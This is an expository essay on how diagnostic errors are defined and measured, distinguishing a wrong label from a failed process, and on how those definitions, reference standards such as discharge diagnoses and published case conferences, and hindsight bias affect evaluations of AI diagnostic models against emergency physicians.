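# Wrong label or failed process: judging the errors and delays of clinical AI systems

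## What counts as a diagnostic error: the label and the process

A diagnostic error is, roughly, a failure to work out what is wrong with a patient, or to work it out in time. People who study these errors ask separately whether the label (the name of the illness the patient is given) was right and whether the process was sound. The process runs from the first questions, through the tests and the reasoning, to passing on the results. The two judgments can differ, because careful doctors sometimes reach the wrong diagnosis and careless ones sometimes reach the right one by luck.

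AI systems now do some diagnostic work. They propose diagnoses from patients' records, warn when an infection seems to be turning dangerous, read breast X-rays, and, as chatbots, advise people who have not yet seen anyone. To measure how often such a system errs, an evaluator must decide whether to judge the label or the process, and needs a way to find out the right answer. Both problems also arise with human doctors, and the vocabulary for them comes from two decades of research on doctors. The researchers have not agreed on a single definition of diagnostic error.

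### Graber's definition and the hundred cases

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) counted a diagnosis as an error if it was unintentionally delayed, wrong or missed, as judged in hindsight from "the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". A diagnosis was delayed if "sufficient information was available earlier", wrong if the doctor made another diagnosis before the correct one, and missed if no one ever made a diagnosis. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) still list this definition first in their table of widely used definitions in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*.

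The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *What is Diagnostic Error?* illustrates a wrong diagnosis with a patient who is having a heart attack but is told the pain is acid indigestion. *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors* (Schiff, Kim and colleagues, 2005) includes cases discussed at two urban hospitals that illustrate the other two kinds, delayed and missed diagnoses. In the delayed case, a 49-year-old smoker came to the emergency department after two weeks of coughing and breathlessness. His chest X-ray showed a markedly enlarged heart, and the report listed fluid around the heart among the things to rule out, but the doctors sent him home with antibiotics for pneumonia. A week later he came back, worse, and an emergency ultrasound found a massive collection of fluid, which contained cancer cells. The diagnosis counts as delayed because the clue was already on the first X-ray. In the missed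 case, a 50-year-old woman with asthma had new back pain. A CT scan of her chest came back with no sign of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and she went home. Three days later she collapsed in the waiting room and died. The autopsy showed a ruptured aortic aneurysm.

Missed, wrong and delayed diagnoses overlap, and it matters little which category a case is put in. The man with fluid around his heart had a delayed diagnosis, but he also had a wrong one, pneumonia. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly points out that nobody can call a diagnosis missed until somebody has recognised the condition, so many missed diagnoses are very late ones.

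Whether a diagnosis counts as an error depends on the "more definitive information" used to judge it. Evaluators call this finding or judgement a reference standard, or a gold standard when they treat it as settling the matter. The classic gold standard is the autopsy. Graber (2013), in *The incidence of diagnostic error in medicine*, accepts that title but lists the drawbacks. Only some patients are autopsied, the link between the doctors' diagnosis and the pathologist's findings is often unclear, and autopsies also reveal abnormalities that made no difference to the patient in life. For most patients, the later information is weaker: a second scan, the course of the illness, or the discharge diagnosis, which may itself be wrong. Researchers avoid the problem only when they set the correct diagnosis beforehand, as in the studies Graber describes that send "secret shoppers" with a textbook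 case of a common disease into ordinary clinics. In one such study, internists misdiagnosed 13 percent of them.

Graber and colleagues studied the causes of diagnostic errors rather than their frequency. They collected 100 cases involving internists from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis made in life, quality assurance work and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and, where they could, interviewed the people involved. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. In seven cases the team found only "no-fault" causes, such as an illness that presented atypically or a patient who gave misleading information. In the other 93 they identified 548 factors, or 5.9 per case. System faults, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65 of the 100 errors and cognitive factors to 74, so 46 cases must have had both. Lack of knowledge was rarely the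 cause, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis.

The study included only errors, so it left out any doctor who closed prematurely on what happened to be the right diagnosis. It therefore cannot show how often a poor process ends in a correct diagnosis, and without that number nobody can judge from these figures how dangerous premature closure is. It might reliably lead to error, or it might occur in most consultations and usually do no damage.

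### Where the paired terms come from

Graber's definition concerns the label, and his list of causes concerns the process, but he does not seem to have used the terms "label failure" and "process failure" as a pair. The 2005 abstract has "system-related" and "cognitive" factors. The 2013 review has "breakdowns in the diagnostic process", with no matching phrase for the label. In the slides of a later talk, *The Timeline to Diagnostic Safety*, Graber (2016) refers to 535 "root causes", where the 2005 abstract has 548, and adopts a definition that others had written in the meantime. Later readers put his findings into process language. *Automated identification of diagnostic labelling errors in medicine*, for example, describes the 5.9 factors per case as 5.9 "process errors".

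David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the distinction between the label and the process in 2014. Gordon Schiff and colleagues had earlier drawn three overlapping circles for errors in the diagnostic process, misdiagnoses (including late and missed ones) and harm to the patient. If a laboratory switches two patients' blood samples, that is a process error. It also leads to a misdiagnosis if one of the patients receives the wrong diagnosis as a result, and to harm if that patient then has toxic treatment. But the three don't always occur together. A prostate cancer found only at autopsy, in a man who died of something else, is a missed diagnosis with no mistake behind it and no harm. A patient who dies of a heart attack without ever having had chest pain or other symptoms has suffered misdiagnosis and harm, again without an identifiable mistake. In the group's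 experience, most process errors did not harm the patient.

Newman-Toker kept process and label as the two axes and named their combinations. He defined a label failure as an incorrect diagnosis or no diagnosis, for instance because the patient left before anyone could make one.

| | Correct label | Wrong label, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Process failed** | A "lucky" diagnosis or near miss: a doctor omits the spinal tap that would rule out bleeding around the brain in a patient with a sudden, violent headache, and nothing comes of it. Also overdiagnosis: a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. | Preventable error: a doctor orders no electrocardiogram for a patient with chest pain, and a heart attack goes down as acid reflux. |
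| **Process sound** | Neither failure: adequate work leads to the right diagnosis. | Unavoidable error: the disease is in a phase without symptoms that the best available screening cannot detect, or medicine has not yet discovered it. |

Overdiagnosis is hard to classify as a diagnostic error, because a screening programme can find a harmless cancer while working as its designers intended. Some writers do not count it as an error at all.

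The table treats process as either failed or sound. Newman-Toker thought this too coarse and used three grades. Substandard work falls below what is normal for the setting. Suboptimal work meets that norm but falls short of the best possible care. Optimal work is what the most skilled clinician would do with every relevant test and enough time. He calls a wrong label after substandard work a preventable error. After suboptimal work the error is reducible, because the remedy is to spread better methods or pay for better equipment. After optimal work it is unavoidable until science advances.

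The grade of an error therefore depends on where and when it happens. Missing a stroke that a scan would have shown is a reducible error at a hospital without a scanner, but a preventable one at a hospital that had a scanner and didn't use it, even if the patient and the wrong label are the same. The grade also depends on whose process is under review. In Newman-Toker's example, a patient misdiagnoses himself from the internet. The error is unavoidable for clinicians, because none was involved, but reducible for the health system as a whole.

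### Which combinations count as errors

Everyone agrees that it is a diagnostic error to label a heart attack as reflux because no electrocardiogram was done. Definitions differ on the other combinations of label and process, especially a wrong label that follows a sound process.

Graber counts a wrong diagnosis as an error even when nobody was at fault, which is why his study has a no-fault category. Schiff's later definition, from 2009, excludes such cases because it covers only a mistake or failure in the process that leads to a wrong, missed or late diagnosis. Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher in Houston, draws much the same boundary by defining diagnostic error as a missed opportunity, meaning a point at which the information then available would have supported a correct or earlier diagnosis. His definition does not require harm, but it does require evidence that somebody omitted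 the right step or took a wrong one at that time.

Singh's version is attractive because it takes timing into account. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe a patient who sees a doctor with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C and is diagnosed with influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C, and a second doctor takes a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia. Perhaps the first doctor overlooked a crackle in the lungs, or perhaps there was no pneumonia yet to find. Either way, the label is influenza on the first day and pneumonia on the third, but the first doctor missed an opportunity to diagnose pneumonia only if the crackle was there.

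Graber's definition partly depends on judging the process. To call a diagnosis delayed, one must show that sufficient information was available earlier, which means judging the work at that earlier point. Delay is the only one of his three kinds of error that nobody can establish from the final label alone.

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, went back to defining diagnostic error by the result. It defines an error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The communication requirement was new. A hospital that correctly identifies a tumour but never tells the patient has made no error in the label, yet the patient is no better off than if the hospital had missed the tumour. The report separately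 classes process failures that don't affect the explanation as near misses. In its example, a radiologist reports a chest X-ray as normal, but the family doctor looks at the image and spots something that needs following up.

The drawback of this approach is its vagueness. The committee set no time limit for "timely", reasoning that some diagnoses take minutes and others months. AHRQ reports the complaint that neither "accurate" nor "timely" has a standard meaning, so reviewers must rely on their own judgment of what was adequate.

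AHRQ also has its own term, "diagnostic safety event", which Khan and colleagues describe as a combination of the earlier ideas. An event has occurred if a diagnosis was delayed, wrong or missed (Graber's three kinds) and there was at least one missed opportunity to do better with the information that existed at the time (Singh's condition). An event has also occurred if an accurate diagnosis was available but nobody told the patient, which is the National Academies' addition. Singh's condition again excludes a wrong label reached after sound work, so an evaluator who counts errors by Graber's definition and one who counts diagnostic safety events can report different totals for the same patients, even if both count correctly.

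### Scoring the process

Reviewers need a reference to check a label against and a list of possible failures to judge the process by. The most used list is the DEER (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research) taxonomy, which came out of the project by Schiff and colleagues. It divides diagnosis into seven stages: access to care, history-taking, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. Each stage has its own list of failures. Those under testing include a doctor not ordering a needed test, a laboratory mixing up samples, a result not reaching the doctor, and a doctor not acting on a result. A reviewer reads the patient's chart and marks which failures occurred and where. Schiff and colleagues compare the stage to the anatomical site of a disease and the failure to the lesion.

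Such a list makes it possible to add the comparison group that Graber's study lacked. In *Diagnostic Process Failure Points Associated With Diagnostic Failure in the Hospital*, Lam, Dalal and colleagues applied a version of DEER with 41 possible failures to 349 patients from the general medical wards of one academic medical centre. Reviewers had found a diagnostic error in 113 of them and none in the other 236. After weighting for how the patients were sampled, those with an error averaged 4.66 process failures each and those without averaged 0.89.

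Process failures and wrong labels are plainly connected, but patients without an error still averaged 0.89 process failures each, and they are the large majority. Graber cites an old estimate by the psychologist Arthur Elstein that 10 to 15 percent of diagnoses are wrong. Take the lower figure and suppose that the hospital's averages hold generally. Among 100 patients, the ten with an error would account for about 47 process failures and the other ninety for about 80. Most process failures would then have happened to people who received an acceptable diagnosis, and a review that started from wrong labels would miss them. (At 15 percent, the two groups would have nearly equal totals.) The calculation is crude, and the gap between 4.66 and 0.89 may be too wide, because a reviewer who believes a diagnosis was wrong has a reason to look harder for earlier failures.

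The other common tool, the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, is used with Singh's definition. It has 13 statements about the case, and the reviewer rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Khan and colleagues explain that the first twelve cover aspects of the diagnostic process and are not added up to a score. The thirteenth records the reviewer's overall impression, which decides whether there was an error. So reviewers consider the same things in the same order, but the verdict is still one clinician's judgement. The review is slow and needs people who are competent to diagnose, and few use the instrument outside research and academic hospitals.

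A seven-point rating at least lets reviewers record doubt. Zwaan and Singh argue that reviewers should routinely grade errors on a scale, since a forced yes or no hides the cases on which reasonable people would disagree. Schiff's group met many such cases, including that of a 25-year-old woman with abdominal pain, bleeding and a positive pregnancy hormone test. A radiology resident and an obstetrician read her ultrasound as showing an empty uterus, which suggested a pregnancy outside the womb, and she received methotrexate, a drug that ends such pregnancies. The next morning a senior radiologist read the same images as a normal pregnancy. After reviewing every aspect of the case, the group was still not certain who had been right, even though the first reading looks like a clear mistake. The first question on the group's checklist for reviewers is how certain the correct diagnosis is, even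 now.

### The case for hiding the outcome

Once people know how a case ended, they tend to judge the earlier decisions more harshly and to find the warning signs more obvious than they were. Graber's definition is very open to this hindsight bias because it relies on what emerged eventually. McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, thought the bias had led their profession to call far too many things errors. All three also co-authored Schiff's paper of the same year.

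McNutt and colleagues discuss two cases that AHRQ's own teaching website had published as mistakes. In one, a 50-year-old radiologist who was short of breath read his own chest X-ray as consistent with pneumonia. He died of a heart attack, with fluid in his lungs. Several radiologists who knew the cause of death then looked at the film and found it consistent with fluid. McNutt and colleagues cite research in which two university radiologists identified the signs on films of suspected pneumonia with only "fair to good" reliability, so any two radiologists might have disagreed about this film.

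They therefore make two demands. First, an independent panel should assess the work itself without learning whether the outcome was good or bad. The panel should judge whether the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the problem) was reasonable, whether the doctors ordered the tests appropriate to that list, and whether they weighed the risks of pursuing one condition at the expense of another. Second, nobody should call a case a preventable error without a gold standard, by which they mean criteria clear enough that different observers would agree when applying them. They accept that this might make it impossible to define diagnostic error by outcomes at all.

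Their gold standard differs from Graber's definitive information. No one disputed what had killed the radiologist, but there was no standard for how the X-ray should have been read on the day he took it. A reference standard for the label has to establish what the patient had, while one for the process has to establish what a competent person should have concluded from the evidence at the time. Either can exist without the other, and Schiff's group had neither for the pregnant woman's ultrasound.

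The second case was a 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain. Her doctors treated her for a possible heart attack, and she died of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the aorta. The published discussion blamed the doctors in part for overlooking a small calcium deposit on her X-ray, which the website had to magnify before its readers could see it. McNutt and colleagues reply with some arithmetic, which they call a "back of the envelope" analysis. Among patients with chest pain, they assume, there is at most one dissection for every 250 cases of acute coronary syndrome, the blocked or narrowed heart arteries that cause heart attacks. Suppose doctors search every such patient for a dissection, with a perfect test, and that each dissection they find means a life saved. The search delays anticoagulants, the clot-preventing drugs that coronary patients need, and suppose the delay causes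 death or a heart attack in an extra 1 percent of them. For each dissection, then,

250 × 0.01 = 2.5

coronary patients come to harm. Two or three people die or have a heart attack for every life saved.

The assumptions about the test favor the search. Schiff's paper gives 83 percent as the share of dissections that older CT scanners detected, and at that rate the number of patients harmed per life saved rises to three. Other parts of the calculation are weaker. It weighs heart attacks that patients may survive against lives, and its result depends on the 1 percent rate of harm, which is assumed. It also applies only to a search of everyone. If doctors could pick out a group in which dissection was as common as one in 50 coronary cases, the same 1 percent rate would mean one patient harmed for every two lives saved, and they ought to search. So the argument clears the doctors in this case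 only if the woman looked like the average patient with chest pain, as McNutt and colleagues believe she did.

The objections don't refute the general point that even the best available policy can guarantee a wrong label for a few patients. Someone who sees only those patients, and knows how they died, will mistake the policy for negligence.

Zwaan and Singh report a case, discussed by 21 experts, that raises the same issue. A woman of 48 came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The physician suspected a bowel obstruction and discussed it with her. They agreed that she would try a laxative first, which could spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan, and come back if it failed. It failed, and a scan the next day showed an obstruction from a hernia. Most of the panel would call this a delayed diagnosis if a hernia had been likely at the first visit. If constipation had been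 much more likely, waiting could count as good practice. The judgement therefore depends on how probable the hernia looked on the first day, which is what hindsight distorts most. Graber's word "unintentionally" might exclude the case anyway, since the delay was deliberate.

On the other side, the National Academies committee defined diagnostic error by the result because the patient "bears the ultimate risk of harm", and what matters to patients is whether they receive an accurate explanation in time. If a woman dies of a dissection while her doctors treat her heart, the harm to her is the same even if they followed a defensible policy. Newman-Toker makes a related practical argument that if only blameworthy errors count, the statistics will omit the harm from unavoidable and reducible ones, which removes the reason to invest in a better test or make an existing one more widely available.

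Reviewing process alone has a further problem, which McNutt and colleagues do not address. A blinded panel judges a doctor's work against accepted practice, so it cannot discover that the practice itself is bad. If every emergency department handles a certain kind of dizziness the same way, and a fair number of the patients turn out to have had strokes, panels will keep judging the work reasonable until someone counts how many of those patients had strokes.

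One group of reviewers can score the label using all the later information, while a second group scores the diagnostic process without it. The second group would need to see ordinary cases mixed in with those that ended badly, because reviewers who receive only flagged charts can guess that the outcome was bad.

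## Emergency patients: AI diagnoses compared with the discharge diagnosis

A patient admitted through the emergency department usually receives two recorded diagnoses, one from the emergency physician at admission and one from the ward doctors at discharge. By discharge, the ward doctors have had days to run tests and watch how the illness responds to treatment, so their diagnosis can serve as the "more definitive information" in Graber's definition. Hospitals have used the discharge diagnosis to audit emergency physicians' diagnoses, and researchers now use it, or something close to it, to score AI systems.

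### Auditing the physicians

*Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the emergency and discharge diagnoses of 755 patients who went from the emergency room of a Swiss university hospital to an internal medicine ward. Two experienced internists independently rated each pair of diagnoses without knowing how long the patient had stayed or whether they had survived. They found a substantial difference in 93 cases, or 12.3 percent. In 68 of these, the emergency diagnosis was not on the list of discharge diagnoses, as with a patient who came in with constipation and turned out to have pancreatitis. In the other 25, it was on the list but no longer at the top.

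Only 436 of the 755 pairs were identical, so comparing the wording alone would have shown far more disagreement. In 190 pairs the ward had only made the diagnosis more precise, for instance by adding a risk score to "atrial fibrillation". In another 36 the main discharge diagnosis was a complication that nobody could have foreseen at admission. One patient arrived with pneumonia, but the main discharge diagnosis was sepsis that had cut off the blood supply to both legs. If the raters had counted such complications as errors, the error rate would have been 17.1 percent (129 of 755). The raters had to draw these distinctions from the diagnoses alone, and they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their differences by discussion.

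Patients with a discrepancy stayed in hospital longer (10.3 days on average, against 6.9) and more of them died there (8.6 percent, against 3.8). The study can't show whether the wrong label caused the harm or whether complicated illnesses are both harder to label and more dangerous.

Rating pairs of diagnoses by hand is slow, and *Automated identification of diagnostic labelling errors in medicine* describes a way to automate it. The method uses the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a tree of diagnoses that branches from 22 chapters, such as metabolic diseases, down to 12,161 specific codes. The simplest version counts the steps in the tree from one diagnosis to the other. Two complications of the same type of diabetes are close together, while a metabolic disease and a cancer are far apart because they belong to different chapters. Another version gives extra weight to steps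 between chapters, on the view that mistaking a metabolic disease for a cancer is worse than mistaking it for another metabolic disease. The other two versions use formulas from language processing that also consider how far down the tree the branches split. In every version, a pair counts as discrepant if the distance between the two diagnoses exceeds a chosen cut-off.

On the 755 Swiss patients, the four versions did almost equally well, with an area under the curve between 0.853 and 0.856. The program will therefore rank a pair of diagnoses that the raters called discrepant as further apart than a pair they called similar about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It might do worse on a hospital's everyday data, because physicians coded these diagnoses specially for the research, whereas hospitals may choose codes with revenue in mind. The tree also wasn't built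 for this purpose. Symptoms have their own chapter, so "chest pain" is far from "heart attack", though a rater might well call the second a more precise version of the first.

The distance between two codes also does not distinguish a mistake from a complication. Hautz and his co-authors therefore recommend using the program as a trigger, a signal that somebody should read the chart and look for a failure in the process. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, on this kind of chart review, using 288 emergency visits from two groups that hospitals had selected with other electronic triggers. The models were about equally good at separating visits with a missed opportunity for diagnosis from the rest, but they applied different thresholds when they had to answer yes or no.

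Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, repeated the audit at a hospital in Fribourg. They found discrepancies in 52 of 515 patients (10.1 percent). They avoid calling these "errors" because error is hard to measure directly and the word sounds like a reproach. A "discrepancy" means only that the emergency and discharge diagnoses differ, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

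That word is a sensible choice, but the study doesn't use it consistently. It counted an emergency diagnosis as correct if the doctors could not reasonably have identified the later one at the time. It also counted a diagnosis as correct if it explained the patient's complaint and missed no warning sign, even when the discharge diagnosis was different. Both rules depend on what the emergency physician could have seen, so the count of labels includes a judgement about the process. The lead investigator classified 381 of the cases alone and could read in the discharge letters how the patients had fared, which could have introduced hindsight bias. The two Swiss rates are similar but measure slightly different things.

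### The Boston experiment

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI language models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) in internal medicine. The cases were 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom went on to a general medical ward or intensive care. Each model and physician gave a differential diagnosis for every patient at three points in the visit: at triage, where a nurse decides how urgent the case is, after the emergency physician's evaluation, and at admission. The models and physicians worked only from the written record.

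*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 79 patients, lists what that record contained at each stage. At triage it contained little beyond age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The next stage added the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, along with laboratory and imaging results. The last added the admission note, including the ward team's assessment and plan.

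Two other physicians independently read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis, which is a more careful reference standard than a discharge code. They then graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success, meaning that the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on a list of up to five.

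To hide the source of each list, a program put them all in the same format and spelled out abbreviations. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and it mostly was. One grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4 percent of the lists. The other did so for 83.6 percent but was nearly always right when he guessed, identifying the source correctly for 15.2 percent of the lists and incorrectly for about 1 percent.

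At triage, o1 succeeded for 67.1 percent of patients, against 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two physicians. After the emergency physician's evaluation, the figures were 72.4 percent against 61.8 and 52.6. At admission they were 81.6 percent against 78.9 and 69.7, which put the better physician two patients behind o1. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. GPT-4o did worse than o1 overall. Before reconciling their grades, the graders gave the same score to only 54 percent of the lists (a kappa of 0.51), so small gaps are weak evidence.

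Other hospitals have seen similar results with different models. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* reports on 154 emergency patients at a hospital of Zhejiang University in China. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0 percent of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok3 each in 86.0 percent, and junior emergency physicians in 77.5 percent.

All of these models are old by now. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and most of the other experiments in the Boston paper used o1-preview, which came out three months earlier. Brodeur and colleagues note that o3 and other models had already replaced o1-preview, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and newer models. Today's models may well do better, but the limits of the experiment's design apply to any model. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency physicians spend much of their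 effort deciding who needs treatment at once and who can go home, and a list of diagnoses doesn't test that.

### When the right label first appears

Most evaluations ask for one diagnosis per patient, so they can detect a wrong label but not a late one. If the AI gives a diagnosis at each of three stages, an evaluator can record when the right label first appears and measure any delay by the number of stages that came before it.

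The Boston paper gives totals for each stage but doesn't trace individual patients from one stage to the next. If nobody dropped a correct diagnosis after listing it, the totals imply the following numbers of patients.

| | First right at triage | First right after the emergency physician's evaluation | First right at admission | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 51 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| **Physician 1** | 42 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
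| **Physician 2** | 38 | 2 | 13 | 23 |

The first physician and o1 score almost the same in the final column. They differ mostly in timing, which a score taken at admission would not show.

If one participant names the right diagnosis early, that can be evidence that another participant's later diagnosis was delayed. At triage, o1 listed the right diagnosis for 51 patients and the first physician did for 42. So for at least nine patients, o1 listed it and the physician did not, although both had read the same few lines. This is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the clue was there, because o1 answered without knowing the outcome. It isn't conclusive, since a list of five can contain the right disease by luck or because the disease is common. An evaluator could ask several models or physicians and require that most of them list the right diagnosis.

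Stages are also a rough unit of time. Patients in the 2019 Swiss study spent an average of six and a half hours in the emergency room, and a delay that long matters a great deal for a heart attack but hardly at all for many other conditions. A diagnostic label can also stay the same while confidence in it changes. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes ER-Reason, a test with 194 cases based on emergency notes. It scores whether a model's confidence in a diagnosis shifts in the right direction, and by the right amount, as each piece of evidence arrives.

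The later stages have another weakness, which is that the record increasingly contains other doctors' conclusions. By admission, a model can do well by repeating the ward team's assessment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, looked into this with 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of anonymised records from the same Boston hospital. Among the recorded diagnoses that the early evidence clearly supported, 43 percent already appeared word for word in the text given to the models. Every AI system found fewer of the remaining diagnoses, which it had to infer, while a clinician who did the same task found both kinds about equally often. (The size of the models' gap is uncertain, because the figures for the two kinds are too low to fit the overall results.)

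The triage result is the most informative part of the Boston experiment because o1 had the least to copy at that stage, apart from the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. Its lead over the better of the two physicians was also widest then.

### What can be wrong with the discharge diagnosis

The illness may have changed between the two diagnoses, as it did in the 36 Swiss patients with unforeseeable complications. A program that compared only their labels would have wrongly counted these changes as errors by the emergency physicians. Diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit itself can also depend on later information. Li and colleagues used such diagnoses and had a language model check each of the 242,729 labels against the information available up to the time of admission. The model classified 30.4 percent as impossible to derive from that information, because they depended on such things as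 a bacterial culture that came back later or a scan at another hospital. That share may be too high. Only 16 percent of the visits had laboratory results dated before admission, so the file may have been missing some evidence that the emergency physicians had. Still, scoring a model against all the labels would penalize it for missing diagnoses that nobody could have made at the time.

Scoring against the discharge diagnosis can also penalize a model for good practice. If a doctor rightly suspects a blood clot in the lung and a scan rules it out, the clot won't be among the final diagnoses, and a model that listed it will seem to have made a mistake. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found 77 percent of the well-supported diagnoses, but only 27 percent of its suggestions matched one of them. The clinician did no better on a smaller sample, finding 68 percent, with 20 percent of suggestions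 matching.

*MTDiag* (2026), another set of test cases built from MIMIC-IV, handles later findings by excluding patients. Among those who were admitted, it keeps only cases in which at least one discharge diagnosis matches one of the emergency physician's. The stated reason is that it would be unfair to expect a model to reach a diagnosis that wasn't clear to the physicians who saw the patient. But some of the excluded patients had an illness that the emergency physicians could have found but overlooked. The remaining cases can show whether a model makes mistakes that the physicians avoided, but they hardly show whether it would have caught the physicians' own mistakes, which anyone hoping to reduce diagnostic error with AI needs to know.

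The first label can also influence the discharge diagnosis, because it determines which tests the patient has. Doctors who suspect a heart attack measure cardiac enzymes and may never order the scan that would show a torn aorta. This problem affects *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which turns 9,302 chest-pain visits from MIMIC-IV into an interactive exercise. The model starts with the triage information and orders tests one at a time, each at a price, before naming a diagnosis. Another model then scores the answer against the discharge diagnosis. The exercise can return results only for tests that the patient had. If the model orders a scan that the doctors never ordered, it is charged but gets no result, even if the request was reasonable. The missing result also reveals that the doctors did not suspect the condition the scan would have shown.

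The best of the ten models in that study, Qwen3.8-27B, was right for about half the patients in a sample of 400, and the models missed between 24 and 45 percent of the heart attacks, torn aortas and other emergencies. Some of these failures were plainly the models' own errors. The models tended to base a diagnosis on a single test result, and in 45 percent of the failed cases the same model failed again when given the whole record at once. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some cases can't be solved from the record and that the discharge diagnosis may itself contain errors, and the failure rates don't separate these problems from the models' errors.

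Hautz and colleagues trust the discharge diagnosis mainly because the patient got better under it. But patients also get better on their own, or because fluids and rest help with many illnesses, and some errors come to light only after the patient has gone home. In the Fribourg study, the odds of a later discrepancy were 70 percent lower when a specialist from another department had seen the patient in the emergency room. Specialists may be right more often, or doctors may call them for illnesses that are easy to recognise, such as a major stroke. But Ackfeld and colleagues also suggest that ward doctors may be less willing to challenge a specialist's opinion. If so, some of the agreement is deference, and an unchallenged wrong diagnosis from a specialist would be counted as correct.

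### How an imperfect reference changes a score

The effect of such errors is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* and the reference standard with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to go wrong on the patients whom the reference mislabels than on any others. The model matches the reference when both are right, with probability *ar*. It also matches when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must be the same. Therefore

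measured agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

For a model that is 95 percent accurate and a reference that is 90 percent accurate, this gives

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

The model scores 86 percent, nine points less than it deserves. Even a perfect model would score only 90. Comparisons shrink too: a physician who is right 85 percent of the time would score 78, so a true lead of ten points for the model would look like eight. If the accuracy of the reference is known, an evaluator can work backwards from the measured agreement *m* to the true accuracy:

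*a* = (*m* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1)

When the diagnosis is open-ended, two wrong answers rarely match, so the second term is close to zero and the model's score drops slightly further, to about 85.5 percent.

Reference errors that are independent of the models' errors lower the scores of all good models but don't change their ranking. Errors that a model shares with the reference are worse. Suppose the reference mislabels 100 of 1,000 patients.

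| | Model's errors | Of these, shared with the reference | True accuracy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 50 | 5 | 95% | 86% |
| **Mostly shared errors** | 100 | 60 | 90% | 92% |
| **Copy of the reference** | 100 | 100 | 90% | 100% |

The most accurate model scores lowest, and the model that repeats every error in the reference gets a perfect score. In a yes-or-no task, a model's measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the reference's errors.

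An AI system can easily come to share them. If the emergency physician's wrong diagnosis is in the notes, the model may adopt it, and the ward doctors may have kept the same diagnosis until discharge. A model may also learn a hospital's mistakes from its records. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the labels from visits they had not set aside for testing. It then matched the recorded diagnoses better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, scoring 0.51 against 0.40 for the best model without that training. (The score combines the share of recorded diagnoses found with the share of listed diagnoses that match.) Much of the gain was probably real, since copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient scored only 0.13, so local habits alone don't produce a high score. But the test labels came from the same hospital as the training labels, and if its doctors regularly mislabel some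 condition, a model that has learned to do the same will score higher.

Both kinds of error can affect the Swiss audits. Ward doctors can make their own mistakes, which make the emergency physicians look worse than they are, or repeat the emergency room's mistakes, which make the emergency physicians look better than they are. Hautz and colleagues believe that their 12.3 percent is probably too low, while Ackfeld and colleagues think that their 10.1 percent could be too high or too low. To find out, someone would have to diagnose a sample of the patients again without seeing the first label. The Boston reviewers had seen that label because they read the whole record.

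## Published teaching cases: matching an AI answer to the printed diagnosis

A discharge diagnosis can repeat the emergency room's mistake, so evaluators who want a more reliable diagnosis to compare against often use the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. In each one, an expert receives the history and early test results of a patient who was hard to diagnose and argues for a diagnosis, and the journal then prints the final diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the cases as puzzles that generally end in a "definitive, pathology-confirmed diagnosis", meaning that a pathologist found the disease in a sample from the patient.

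Most tests of AI on these cases provide the history and results all at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 conferences from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step encounters in which the AI had to request this information. The study scored the label by whether the final answer matched the printed diagnosis, and scored the process only by the cost of the workup.

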